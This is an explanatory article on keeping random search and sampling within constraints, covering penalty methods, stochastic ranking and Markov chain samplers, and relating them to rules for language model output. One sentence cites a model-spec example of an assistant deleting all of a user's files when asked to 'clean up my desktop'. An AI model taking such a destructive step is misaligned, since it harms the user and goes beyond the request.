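# Constraining stochastic search to acceptable states, and why this is hard for large language models

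## What does it mean to keep a random search within acceptable states?

Stochastic search methods look for solutions to a problem by making random choices. Engineers use them when there are too many possible solutions to list and no formula gives the best one, for example when planning delivery routes or tuning a robot's controller. Most such problems have constraints, which are rules a solution must satisfy whatever its other merits. For decades, engineers have had methods for keeping a random search within such rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce their output by random draws, which raises the question of whether the same methods can keep them within rules too.

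A courier has twenty parcels and a van that may carry 800 kilograms. Each parcel earns a fee, and the courier wants the load with the highest total fee. The *search space* is the set of all candidates the method could produce. Here it contains every possible load, and since each parcel is either in the van or out of it, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, of them. The *objective* is the quantity to maximise, in this case the total fee. A simple program starts from some load and repeats two steps. First, it draws a *proposal*, a new candidate chosen at random, for example by adding a parcel, removing one, or exchanging one in the van for one outside it. Then the *acceptance step* determines whether the proposal replaces the current load. Hill climbing, the simplest rule, accepts only a higher fee, so it can get stuck at a load that no single change improves. To help the search escape such loads,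 simulated annealing also accepts some worse ones, but less often as the run goes on.

The weight limit divides the search space in two. Loads of 800 kilograms or less form the *acceptable set*, which optimisation textbooks call the feasible region. A *checker* is any procedure that determines whether a candidate belongs to this set. The courier's checker adds up the weights on the labels, which is quick and can be done before anyone lifts a parcel. The limit is a *hard constraint* because no fee can make an overweight load acceptable. A *soft constraint* allows violations but penalises them. For instance, the courier might prefer not to put glassware at the bottom but still do it for enough money.

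### Finding one candidate and drawing many

The courier has an optimisation problem, so one good load is enough, however the program finds it. A van manufacturer studying axle wear needs to sample instead, which means drawing many loads with the frequencies at which couriers carry them.

Suppose that there are only four loads, K, L, M and N, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that K is overweight. In optimisation the constraint strikes K from the competition and changes nothing else. In sampling it also fixes what the remaining probabilities have to be. L, M and N together have probability 0.6. This is the *acceptable mass*, the probability that one unconstrained draw falls in the acceptable set. Dividing each of the three by 0.6 gives 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, the *conditional target*: the original distribution, restricted to the acceptable set and rescaled to sum to one. In symbols,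 for an acceptable set A,

p(x | A) = p(x) / p(A) if x is in A, and 0 otherwise.

The *support* of the distribution, the set of outcomes with a probability above zero, has shrunk from four loads to three, but L is still three times as likely as N. A procedure that returned L, M and N equally often would never break the weight limit, but it would sample from the wrong distribution.

### Three promises

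An engineer who reports that a search "respects" a limit may mean that only the final result must meet it, or that every candidate tried must. If the courier's program only calculates loads, overweight candidates do no harm during the search, and only the load that leaves the depot has to be within the limit. If the courier tests each load by packing it, a single overweight trial may break an axle.

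Research on Bayesian optimisation distinguishes these two guarantees. The method is used when each trial takes a lot of time or money. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one. In the *constrained* version, only the final answer has to be acceptable. Amini, Van Nieuwenhuyse and Morales-Hernández (2024) point out in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization* that such algorithms may even sample outside the acceptable set on purpose, because those trials help locate its boundary. In the *safe* version, every trial has to be acceptable, including the first. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) gives the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical threshold. The same review describes an intermediate version, in which the search may fail only a limited number of times.

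The strict promise is easier to keep if the checker can evaluate a setting before the engineer tries it. If a formula gives the reactor's temperature for each setting of the dial, the engineer can rule out unsafe settings without trying them. If only the experiment reveals the temperature, the search has to start at a setting the engineer already knows is safe and work outwards. Suppose the reactor runs 20 degrees below the threshold at that setting, and one step of the dial changes the temperature by at most 5 degrees. Then, measurement error aside, every setting less than four steps away is also safe. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) uses a similar bound, on how steeply the unknown function can rise, to obtain a deterministic guarantee, but this requires somebody to know the bound.

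More often, safe methods rely on the statistical model's confidence intervals, so they guarantee safety only with high probability. Practitioners commonly set the interval's width by rule of thumb, at two or three standard deviations. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, such shortcuts often invalidate the theoretical guarantee, though the search may still be cautious in practice, and at least one team reported safety violations after misjudging its model's settings. An engineer who promises that no trial will break the rule is therefore usually assuming something about a function that nobody has fully observed.

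The remaining promise puts a number on failure from the start. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace this approach, chance-constrained optimisation, back to 1958. Let x be the candidate and ξ (the Greek letter xi) everything about the situation that chance decides. For the van, x is the load and ξ the amount of rain that the cardboard soaks up. The rule holds when f(x, ξ) ≤ 0, where f is the true weight minus 800 kilograms. A chance constraint demands that

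P( f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε,

so that the *violation probability*, the probability that the rule fails, is at most ε. A careful reader of such a bound will ask over which cases the probability runs. A courier who overloads the van on at most one trip in a hundred may be overloading it on every wet day, if one day in a hundred is wet. The number of uses matters as well: at a violation probability of one in a thousand, a million trips bring about a thousand overloads. And where there are many rules, they have to share the allowance. The chance that at least one rule fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so twenty rules stay within a joint bound of 1 per cent if each of them fails at most 0.05 per cent of the time.

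Calculating the violation probability can take a lot of computation, even for a single candidate. Geng and Xie class the exact calculation as NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The general fallback is to simulate many cases and count the failures, but this can also require too much computation when there are many sources of uncertainty.

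### What makes one constraint harder than another

Many engineering rules are much harder to check than a limit on a load's weight, which can be read off a label. This is especially true when a computer simulation has to judge each candidate. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Black-Box Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2016) classifies the constraints in such problems by four distinctions. *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods* (Wessing, 2016) turns these distinctions into questions for the first meeting between a client and an optimisation specialist.

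*Quantifiable or yes/no.* A constraint is quantifiable if one can measure how far a candidate is from satisfying or violating it. One case that Le Digabel and Wild collected involves placing radiation monitors on a map where forests and lakes are off limits. A program can compute the distance from a forbidden spot to the nearest permitted one, which gives it a direction to move in. With other constraints, a program can tell only whether a candidate complies. If the compiler for a piece of software must be one of two named products, every other product fails equally, so the search has to guess again.

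A constraint is relaxable if the simulation still gives meaningful results for a candidate that violates it, and unrelaxable if it doesn't. The final design must satisfy both kinds. In a model of a plant that makes styrene, a raw material for plastics, the product must be at least 99 per cent pure, but the simulation can still evaluate intermediate designs that fall short. A search can therefore pass through unacceptable designs on its way to a good one. In a groundwater clean-up problem, by contrast, the rule that six wells may only pump water out is unrelaxable. The simulator can't meaningfully represent a candidate that pumps water in, so evaluating one would give the engineer no useful information.

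The pumping rule can be checked before the simulation starts, by looking at the sign of a number. But the engineers who tuned an optimisation program's internal parameters for speed, on condition that it still solved at least 90 per cent of a set of test problems, had to run the program on those problems to check the condition. Each check then takes as much work as a trial, and the strictest of the three promises is hard to keep, because the candidate has already run by the time the result is known.

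A constraint can be known or hidden. A hidden constraint is not stated in the problem, and a candidate that violates it fails without a usable explanation. The styrene simulation has four documented signals for particular internal failures, but when researchers drew inputs uniformly from the permitted ranges, 60 per cent of runs stopped early for reasons unrelated to those four. Wessing calls hidden constraints the worst kind because they essentially mean dealing with faulty software.

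A hidden constraint is always yes/no and unrelaxable, and can be checked only by simulation, so the four distinctions give nine classes rather than sixteen, eight for known constraints and one for hidden ones. Difficulty tends to grow along the list because the search loses a piece of information at each step: first the distance to the border, then any useful result from beyond it, then the chance to check a candidate before trying it, and finally the knowledge that there is a rule. But the order doesn't always hold. For example, the pumping rule is unrelaxable and trivial to obey, while a quantifiable, relaxable rule can be very slow to check if each measurement takes a day of computing.

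### How a language model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, units of text that are each a word or part of one. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put the size of a typical vocabulary in the order of ten thousand tokens. A user supplies a *prompt*, the text to which the model is to respond. From the prompt and whatever output there is so far, the model computes a *next-token distribution*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling function then picks one token, and *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes this function as taking the distribution and one random number between 0 and 1. Suppose that after the prompt "May I park here?" the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3 and "Perhaps" 0.1. A random number below 0.6 selects "Yes", one from 0.6 up to 0.9 selects "No", and anything higher selects "Perhaps".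 The chosen token joins the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the loop continues until the draw is a marker that ends the output. (Some systems leave out the random number and always take the most probable token.)

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a prompt x and an output of tokens y₁ to y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(end | x, y₁, …, y_T).

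If "No" has probability 0.3, the full stop after it 0.8 and the end marker after that 0.9, the model answers exactly "No." with probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over complete texts. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines a language model the same way. The terms from the courier example apply here too. The acceptable set is a set of texts, the acceptable mass is the sum of their probabilities, and the violation probability is the remainder, for that prompt or for a stated distribution of prompts. The generation loop doesn't check whether a text is acceptable, and Baptista and colleagues note that the methodology has no rigorous logical constraints. Always producing an acceptable text would not be enough, because a model could do that by giving the same harmless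 but useless answer to every prompt.

Some of the rules that people set for these models are as easy to measure as the weight limit. A program can count the words in a reply and report how far it exceeds a maximum of 200. Other rules are harder to measure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's document on how its models should behave, separates adjustable defaults from hard rules that neither users nor developers can override. Most of the hard rules are prohibitions, and one is meant to stop a model from helping someone make a bomb. That constraint is known, but it is doubtful whether anyone can measure how close a chemistry lesson comes to breaking it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also describes an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". The user never stated a rule against that, and unlike the styrene simulation,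 which stops when something is wrong, the assistant may break the rule without anything crashing. Which of the nine classes do such rules belong to, and do some of them fall outside the scheme?

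## How do optimisation methods enforce constraints?

How an engineer can enforce a constraint depends largely on its class, and most of all on whether the checker can measure how large a violation is or only detect it. An engineer who knows the constraint's structure well enough may be able to design the search to generate only acceptable candidates.

Much of the research on these methods concerns *evolutionary algorithms*. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates instead of a single one. In each round, or generation, it makes new candidates (offspring) by randomly altering and combining existing ones, then ranks them by the objective and keeps the best. As Kubalík (2013), in *Constraint-Handling in Evolutionary Algorithms*, points out, nothing in this procedure takes account of constraints, so the engineer has to build them into either the ranking or the steps that generate offspring.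 (Most of this literature minimises the objective, so from here on a lower value is better.)

### Rejecting every violator

The simplest method is to discard each unacceptable candidate and generate another until one passes. Researchers call this the *death penalty*. It requires only a yes/no checker, not a measure of how bad a violation is. If every draw comes independently from the same distribution, the average number of draws per acceptable candidate is one divided by the acceptable mass. For the four loads K, L, M and N, of which K is overweight, the average is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The surviving draws also follow the conditional target exactly, because discarding K doesn't change how often L comes up relative to N.

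The weakness of the death penalty is that the search gets no information from the candidates it discards. A load that is one kilogram too heavy is discarded just like one that is 300 kilograms too heavy, although the first is nearly acceptable. Kubalík warns that the search may stagnate if the acceptable region is very small, and advises using the death penalty only if a fairly large share of the search space is acceptable.

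A relaxed version keeps candidates that break constraints but ranks them behind every acceptable candidate, ordered by how many constraints they break. Such a candidate scores C(1 − s/m), where s is the number of constraints it satisfies, m is the total number, and C is a very large constant. Lower scores are better, so a candidate that breaks two constraints out of ten beats one that breaks five. This gives the search some direction even when a program can only check whether each constraint is broken, not by how much. Two candidates that break the same number of constraints still tie, even if one is much closer to being acceptable.

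### Generating only acceptable candidates

Suppose the courier must visit each of five stops exactly once. If a program replaces one stop in the list with another, the new list always breaks this rule because it contains one stop twice and omits another. Swapping two stops keeps the order valid, so a search that starts from a valid order and makes only swaps will produce only valid candidates.

Another way is to change how the program represents a candidate. With *random keys*, every stop gets a number between 0 and 1, and the van visits the stops from the highest number to the lowest. In Kubalík's example, the numbers 0.17, 0.92, 0.63, 0.75 and 0.29 stand for the order 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Any five different numbers give a valid order, so the algorithm can alter and combine them freely. A small change to the numbers also tends to change the order only slightly, so the search can improve a good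 candidate gradually.

The same idea works for rules that are harder to satisfy by chance. A company wants to connect five sites, A to E, with cables, so that there is exactly one path between any two sites. There are ten possible cables and 1,024 ways to choose which to build, but only 125 of these are valid networks. The program gives every cable a key, goes through them from the highest key to the lowest, and adds each cable unless it would close a loop. Suppose the highest keys are D–E (0.90), C–D (0.85), B–D (0.82), C–E (0.75) and A–C (0.73). The program adds the first three, skips C–E because C and E are already connected through D, and adds A–C. It then stops, because four cables are enough to connect five sites.

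These methods give the strictest guarantee, that every candidate is acceptable, so they can handle unrelaxable constraints. But someone has to find a suitable encoding, and it enforces only the rule it was designed for. For example, random keys ensure that the courier visits each stop once, but not that the van reaches a shop before it closes.

*Repair* starts from an unacceptable candidate and changes it until it complies. If a load weighs 850 kilograms and the limit is 800, the program could keep removing the parcel with the lowest fee per kilogram until the load is within the limit. *Projection* is a stricter kind of repair that replaces the candidate with the nearest acceptable one. Suppose a program must minimise x, where x is at least 1, and it starts at 3 and subtracts 0.8 at each step. It reaches 2.2, then 1.4, then 0.6, which it projects to 1. Every further step also ends at 1, the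 correct minimum.

Projection requires a measure of distance and a way to find the nearest acceptable point. Finding that point is trivial for an upper or lower bound, but can be as hard as the original problem for a complicated region. Projection also doesn't suit sampling. If a program replaces every draw of the overweight load K with its nearest neighbour L, then it produces L, M and N with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. No sampled load is overweight, but L comes up more often than in the conditional target, so the van manufacturer's study of axle wear would be wrong.

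Many programs keep every candidate within simple bounds but enforce other constraints less strictly. COPASI's manual page *Evolutionary Strategy (SRES)* describes a method that keeps each parameter within its limits but allows candidates to violate other constraints during the search. The program adds up the squares of those violations and uses the total when ranking candidates.

### Charging for violations

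A *penalty method* lets the search visit unacceptable candidates but adds to the objective a penalty that grows with the violation. The engineer can then use any method for unconstrained problems, but the penalty has a disadvantage that appears even in very small problems.

Take again the task of minimising x subject to x ≥ 1. The answer is 1. A common penalty is the square of the violation, multiplied by a coefficient r, which turns the objective into

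F(x) = x + r(1 − x)² if x < 1, and F(x) = x otherwise.

Below 1, the slope of F is 1 − 2r(1 − x). It is zero where 1 − x = 1/(2r), so the minimum of F is at

x = 1 − 1/(2r).

With r = 1 this gives 0.5, with r = 10 it gives 0.95, and with r = 100 it gives 0.995. The result gets closer to the border as r grows, but stays outside it for any finite r, because squaring a small violation makes it much smaller. Falling short by 0.001 improves the objective by 0.001 and adds a penalty of only 0.000001r, so even with r = 100 a small enough violation still improves the total.

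Raising r further can also make the search overshoot. With r = 100, the slope of F is 1 on the acceptable side of the border but −199 at x = 0. A program that moves in proportion to the slope, with a step factor of 0.1, would jump from 0 to 19.9 and then move back by only 0.1 per step. An engineer could instead tighten the limit. If the program has to satisfy x ≥ 1.005 with r = 100, the minimum is at exactly 1. But this works only because the slope of the objective is known in advance.

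The penalty can instead be proportional to the violation, r(1 − x), which gives F a slope of 1 − r below the border. For r = 2 the slope is −1, so F falls until x = 1 and rises after it, and the minimum is exactly 1. For r = 0.5 the slope is 0.5, and the search heads towards minus infinity. The penalty is exact once r is greater than 1, the rate at which the objective improves per unit of violation, but in real problems that rate is usually unknown. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) analyses a proportional penalty on a mathematical test problem, where the set of optimal solutions also depends on r. The sharp corner in F at the border also causes difficulties for programs that rely on slopes.

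### Adding a multiplier

An *augmented Lagrangian* keeps the smooth squared penalty and removes its bias. It adds one more term, the constraint multiplied by a number λ (the Greek letter lambda), which engineers call the multiplier:

L(x) = x + λ(1 − x) + r(1 − x)².

Set λ = 1. The x and the −x cancel, leaving 1 + r(1 − x)², and the minimum of that is at exactly x = 1 for any r above zero. A coefficient of 1 now does what a coefficient of a million couldn't do before. (Because the constraint is an inequality, this formula applies only up to x = 1 + λ/(2r). Beyond that point the function is x minus a constant, so it keeps rising and the minimum stays where it is.)

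The right multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable value worsens as the limit tightens. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the minimum value by 0.1, so λ = 1. The engineer usually doesn't know this rate, but the program can estimate it. It starts with λ = 0, minimises L, adds 2r times the remaining shortfall to λ, and minimises again. If the result lies inside the acceptable set, λ falls, but never below zero. With r = 1, the first minimum is at 0.5. The shortfall is 0.5, so λ becomes 1, and the second minimum is exactly at the limit.

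It takes only one correction here because the objective is a straight line. If the program minimises x² under the same constraint, the correct multiplier is 2 and the search approaches it in steps. With r fixed at 10:

| Round | λ | Minimum of L | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 1.818 | 0.9917 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 1.983 | 0.9992 | 0.0008 |

Each round divides the shortfall by eleven while r stays the same. All three results are still outside the acceptable set, so the method guarantees compliance only in the limit, and only for the final answer. It also requires a constraint whose violation the program can measure and a reliable way to minimise L in every round, which is hard to find when L has many local minima.

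### How large should the penalty be?

Evolutionary algorithms usually work without gradients, and research on their penalties has mostly been about choosing the penalty weight r. *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) explains that if r is too small, the search may settle on an unacceptable candidate. If r is too large, the search will probably find an acceptable candidate, but it may be a very poor one because the search hardly explores outside the acceptable set. Exploring there can help, even though the final answer must be acceptable, because unacceptable candidates can bridge separate acceptable regions.

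A *static* penalty keeps the coefficients fixed for the whole run. In a version published by Homaifar, Lai and Qi in 1994, the user divides the violation of each constraint into levels and sets a coefficient for each level. With m constraints and l levels this takes m(2l + 1) parameters, so five constraints and four levels require 45. Even with this many parameters, the method didn't ensure compliance. Runarsson and Yao report that Homaifar, Lai and Qi's solution to one standard test problem violated two of its constraints.

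A *dynamic* penalty rises as the run goes on. Kubalík describes a schedule in which the coefficient in generation t is (Ct)^α, where C and α are constants the user sets. With C = 0.5 and α = 2, the coefficient is 25 in generation 10 and 2,500 in generation 100. The search can therefore explore widely at first but must satisfy the constraints later. Runarsson and Yao expect this to work well if the best unconstrained solution is close to the best acceptable one. If the two are far apart, the low early penalty draws the population towards the wrong region.

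An *adaptive* penalty changes in response to what the search finds. Under one rule, the program lowers the coefficient if the best candidate was acceptable in every one of the last k generations, and raises it if the best candidate was acceptable in none of them. Another method, ASCHEA, is designed to keep about 60 per cent of the population acceptable. It divides the coefficient by about 1.1 when the share is higher and multiplies it by the same factor when the share is lower. When acceptable candidates are scarce, it also pairs them with unacceptable ones to produce offspring near the border. These rules replace one hard choice with several easier ones, though Kubalík notes that the user of the first rule still has to choose k and the two factors by which the coefficient changes.

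Adding up violations of different constraints creates a further difficulty. If the program measures excess weight in grams and delay in hours, a load 500 grams too heavy counts for far more than a delivery three hours late, so somebody has to put the violations on a common scale first.

### Ranking candidates without a coefficient

An evolutionary algorithm that selects by rank uses the penalised objective only to order candidates. In Kubalík's example, one candidate has an objective of 10 and a violation of 7, and a second has an objective of 20 and a violation of 5. With r = 4 their scores are 38 and 40, so the first wins. With r = 6 they are 52 and 50, so the second wins. The order flips at r = 5, and changes to r that stay on one side of 5 don't affect it.

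Runarsson and Yao build their analysis on these flipping points. If r is below all of them, the objective alone determines the ranking (*underpenalisation*). If r is above all of them, the violations decide every comparison in which objective and violation disagree (*overpenalisation*). A useful r has to lie between these extremes, but both change from problem to problem and from generation to generation. The book chapter *Constrained evolutionary optimization* concludes more generally that using different penalty functions is equivalent to using different selection schemes. An engineer might then as well design the ranking directly.

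*Feasibility rules* are the simplest way to enforce constraints. They compare candidates in pairs. If both are acceptable, the one with the better objective value wins. If only one is acceptable, it wins. If neither is, the one with the smaller violation wins. The user doesn't have to set a penalty coefficient. This is in effect overpenalisation and has the same drawback, because a candidate with an excellent objective value that barely violates a constraint still loses to the worst acceptable one.

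The *epsilon method* treats every candidate whose violation is at most ε as acceptable, and lowers ε to zero during the run. Suppose the goal is to minimise the objective, and one candidate has an objective of 10 and a violation of 0.02, while another has an objective of 20 and no violation. With ε = 0.05, the first wins on its objective. Once ε has fallen to 0.01, the second wins because the first's violation exceeds ε. *Analyzing design principles for competitive evolution strategies in constrained search spaces* (2024) points out that at ε = 0 the method becomes a strict ordering in which violations come before the objective.

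Runarsson and Yao's *stochastic ranking* uses chance to balance the objective against constraint violations. The program puts the candidates in a random order and goes down the list, comparing neighbours. If both are acceptable, it compares their objectives. Otherwise, it compares their objectives with probability P_f and their violations the rest of the time. If the second candidate does better in the comparison, the two swap places. The program repeats these sweeps until one produces no swap, or until it has made as many sweeps as there are candidates.

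With P_f = 0 this reduces to the feasibility rules, and with P_f = 1 the ranking ignores the constraints. Between these extremes, small changes in P_f can have large effects because a candidate goes through many comparisons. For example, an unacceptable candidate with an excellent objective value wins a comparison only when the program looks at objectives. The probability that it wins more than half of 200 such comparisons is about 7 per cent at P_f = 0.45, about 22 per cent at 0.475 and 47 per cent at 0.5. Setting P_f slightly below 0.5 therefore keeps most unacceptable candidates low in the ranking but lets a few of the best ones rank highly.

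### Testing stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 benchmark problems with an *evolution strategy*, an evolutionary algorithm for candidates that consist of real numbers. Theirs was a (30, 200) strategy, in which 30 parents produce 200 offspring per generation and the 30 highest-ranked offspring become the next parents. Each offspring is a copy of a parent with random changes, and the typical size of those changes evolves as well. If a change pushed a variable outside its simple bounds, the program tried again up to ten times and then left the variable as it was. All other constraints entered only through the ranking. The researchers set P_f to 0.45 and made 30 independent runs per problem, each with 1,750 generations, or 350,000 evaluations. (One problem got only 175 generations.)

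On six of the 13 problems, all 30 runs of stochastic ranking found the optimum. The researchers compared their results with those Koziel and Michalewicz published in 1999, which came from a different evolutionary algorithm using 1.4 million evaluations per run. That algorithm never found the optimum on four of those six problems, or on a seventh where stochastic ranking found it in 20 of 30 runs. It did better on average on only one problem, and even there six of the 30 stochastic ranking runs beat its best result.

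The results also depended on P_f as the analysis predicts. The best values were between 0.4 and 0.5. At P_f = 0, where every acceptable candidate outranks every unacceptable one, performance was worse on six problems and about the same on the others. At 0.475, performance improved on most problems, but only 6 of 30 runs on problem g10 found any acceptable solution. As P_f rises towards one half and beyond, the share of acceptable candidates in the final population drops until it becomes very difficult to find any, except on one problem whose best unconstrained solution is also acceptable.

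A strong evolution strategy might have produced these results with any constraint method. To test this, Runarsson and Yao ran the same strategy with a dynamic penalty whose coefficient was half the generation number. Stochastic ranking gave better best, median, average and worst results on ten of the 13 problems and tied on one. Squaring the coefficient improved the dynamic penalty's results on most problems, but it still beat stochastic ranking on only one. This is good evidence that the ranking itself helped, but weaker evidence for the recommended range of P_f, because they chose that range on the same 13 problems they used to demonstrate the method. The search settings mattered too. On g10, changing only the rate at which the step sizes adapt improved the results significantly.

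On the problem g05, the best run reached 5126.497, slightly below the known minimum of 5126.498. The problem contains equations that a solution must satisfy exactly, but a random search would almost never find such a solution, so the researchers accepted any candidate that came within a very small tolerance. That tolerance allowed a result below the true minimum. An optimiser works on the acceptable set that the checker defines, even where that set differs slightly from the one its designer intended.

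### What recent algorithms use

Stochastic ranking didn't remain the best method for long. In *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang et al. (2007) reported competitive or better results on 13 benchmark functions. Their method changes its selection scheme with the stage of the search, and one scheme is for populations in which every candidate is already acceptable.

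Algorithms from the last few years still use older techniques as components, prominently the epsilon method. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026) presents an algorithm based on *differential evolution*, which generates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. It sets ε from the violations in the current population. With 100 candidates, ε starts at the 80th smallest violation and is the 20th smallest halfway through the run. After 80 per cent of the evaluations, ε drops to zero, so the last fifth of the run follows the strict ordering. Setting ε from the population avoids the risk of a fixed value, which may admit every candidate on one problem and none on another.

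*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes a program that learns from rewards which of seven constraint-handling techniques to use. The seven include the death penalty, a weighted penalty with a fixed coefficient of 0.3, two feasibility rules, an epsilon rule with a fixed threshold of 0.05, and stochastic ranking. Such a program is useful only if none of the seven is best on every problem and at every stage of a run.

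Other research questions the habit of adding all violations into one number. A single total doesn't show whether a candidate narrowly misses ten limits or badly misses one. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), which covers problems with several objectives, contrasts traditional techniques with newer ones that distinguish the roles of individual constraints.

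All these techniques except restricted encodings, repair and outright rejection allow violations during the search, so they are unsuitable when every trial has to be safe. Guaranteeing that even the final answer is acceptable requires a last check, because a run may end without an acceptable candidate, as 24 of the 30 runs on g10 did.

### Drawing samples from the acceptable set

Sampling needs a different approach because the program must preserve the relative frequencies of the acceptable candidates. A *Markov chain sampler* does this with a random walk. At each step, it proposes a candidate near the current one, and a rule determines whether the walk moves there or stays. Over a long run, the fraction of time the walk spends at each candidate approaches that candidate's probability.

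The four loads are in a row in the order K, L, M, N, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At each step the sampler proposes the load to the left or the right, with equal chances. Under the *Metropolis rule*, it accepts the proposed load if that load is at least as probable as the current one. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the proposed load's probability divided by the current one's, so it accepts a proposed move from L to M with probability 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. To enforce the weight limit, the sampler rejects every move to K, as well as any move off the end of the row. When it rejects a move, it stays at the current load and counts that load again.

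To see why this gives the conditional target, suppose that in 6,000 steps the walk is at L 3,000 times, at M 2,000 times and at N 1,000 times, matching the target proportions of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. From L, the sampler proposes M half the time and accepts two thirds of those proposals, which makes 1,000 moves from L to M. From M, it proposes L half the time and always accepts, which also makes 1,000 moves. Between M and N there are 500 moves in each direction. The walk enters each load as often as it leaves it, so once it has these proportions it keeps them.

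The sampler did not need the total probability of the acceptable candidates, 0.6, because it used only ratios of probabilities, and the rescaling cancels out of a ratio. This makes the method practical in large search spaces, where that total is infeasible to compute.

After a refusal, the sampler must count the current load again. If it instead redrew the proposal until it was acceptable, it would always propose M from L, but would still propose L from M only half the time. In the long run, L, M and N would have probabilities 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, so M would wrongly be the most frequent load. Redrawing is correct when every draw is independent, as with the death penalty, but not when each proposal depends on where the walk is.

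A penalty would not enforce the limit here either. If the sampler multiplied K's probability by 0.1 instead of rejecting it, K would have a weight of 0.04 out of a total of 0.64, and about 6 per cent of the samples would still be overweight. Rejecting K is the same as multiplying its probability by zero, so K is never sampled.

The walk must start inside the acceptable set and be able to reach all of it through acceptable moves. It can when the order is K, L, M, N. If K were between L and M, a walk that started at L would never leave it. Every sample would satisfy the weight limit, but all of them would be L, so we would wrongly conclude that couriers carry nothing else.

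## What happens when the acceptable region is small, broken up or unknown?

The courier's loads are an easy case for a constrained search because a random load has a good chance of being light enough, a few swaps lead from any acceptable load to any other, and the program can check a load before anyone packs it. Many engineering problems lack at least one of these advantages.

### Small regions

Suppose a program draws points uniformly from a cube and keeps those inside the largest ball that fits in it. In two dimensions the cube is a square and the ball is a disc, which fills π/4 of the square, or about 79 per cent. In an even number of dimensions d, the ball's share is π^(d/2) / (2^d × (d/2)!). The average number of draws per acceptable point, again one divided by the acceptable share, grows very quickly:

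| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball | Average draws per acceptable point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.25% | about 400 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | about 41 million |

To see why, let each coordinate run from −1 to 1. A point is inside the ball if the squares of its coordinates add up to at most 1. The square of a random coordinate averages 1/3, so the sum averages 0.67 in two dimensions but 6.7 in twenty. Most points in twenty dimensions therefore fall outside the ball. A point can do so even without an extreme coordinate, because the squares of twenty moderate coordinates can add up to more than 1.

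The number of draws needed also varies widely around the average. In ten dimensions, 400 draws leave a 37 per cent chance of finding no acceptable point, and reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 1,850 draws.

Benchmark problems can be just as sparse. Liang, Runarsson and colleagues (2006), in *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session*, estimated how much of the search space is acceptable in 24 of them. For g10, the problem on which stochastic ranking often found nothing acceptable, the share is 0.0010 per cent, or one point in 100,000. More variables don't always mean a smaller acceptable share. In g02, which has 20 variables, 99.997 per cent of the space is acceptable, compared with 0.0066 per cent in g06, which has only two. For g20, which has 24 variables and 14 equations, Liang and colleagues knew of no acceptable solution, only one that narrowly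 violates the constraints.

This inefficiency affects methods that draw every candidate from the whole space. A random walk that starts inside the ball and takes short steps is far more efficient, because its proposals are close to a point that is already acceptable. But it can get stuck, as the courier's sampler did at L when K stood between L and M.

### Broken regions

The acceptable set of the benchmark g12 is in 729 separate pieces. The search space is a cube with sides of length 10, and a point is acceptable if it lies in one of 729 spheres of radius 0.25, whose centres have whole-number coordinates from 1 to 9. The spheres fill 4.8 per cent of the cube, so a random draw lands in one about once every 21 attempts. The task is to minimise −(100 − r²)/100, where r is the distance from the middle of the cube. The best point is the middle, (5, 5, 5), where the value is −1.

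Finding an acceptable point is therefore easy, but reaching the best one may not be. Neighbouring spheres are at least 0.5 apart, so a program that moves only to acceptable points, in steps shorter than 0.5, can never leave the sphere in which it starts. From the centre of the corner sphere at (1, 1, 1), where the value is −0.52, it can improve to −0.554 on the side that faces the middle of the cube. Every acceptable point within reach is then worse, so the program stops there without any indication that a much better solution exists.

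Longer steps would help if the engineer knew the spacing. From the centre of an inner sphere, a jump of length 1 in a random direction lands in a neighbouring sphere about 9 per cent of the time. Restarting from random points also works, but only one in 729 acceptable starting points is in the middle sphere, so reaching it takes about 15,000 draws on average. In ten dimensions the same grid would contain 3.5 billion spheres, and restarting would take far too many draws to be practical.

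The other option is to let the search pass through the gaps between the spheres. The objective improves steadily towards the middle of the cube, even in the gaps, so a search that sometimes keeps unacceptable candidates can follow it. In Runarsson and Yao's experiments, stochastic ranking found the optimum of g12 in all 30 runs, and the results were worse when every unacceptable candidate ranked behind every acceptable one. However, g12 is a favourable case for such methods. The best point in the whole cube is acceptable, so even a search that ignored the constraint would end up there.

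A large acceptable set can also be broken up. In g24, about 80 per cent of the search space is acceptable, but the acceptable region is split into two separate parts. A search can cross the gaps between parts only if the constraint is relaxable. If a trial in a gap would damage a machine or hurt a patient, the search has to stay in the part where it began.

### Unknown boundaries

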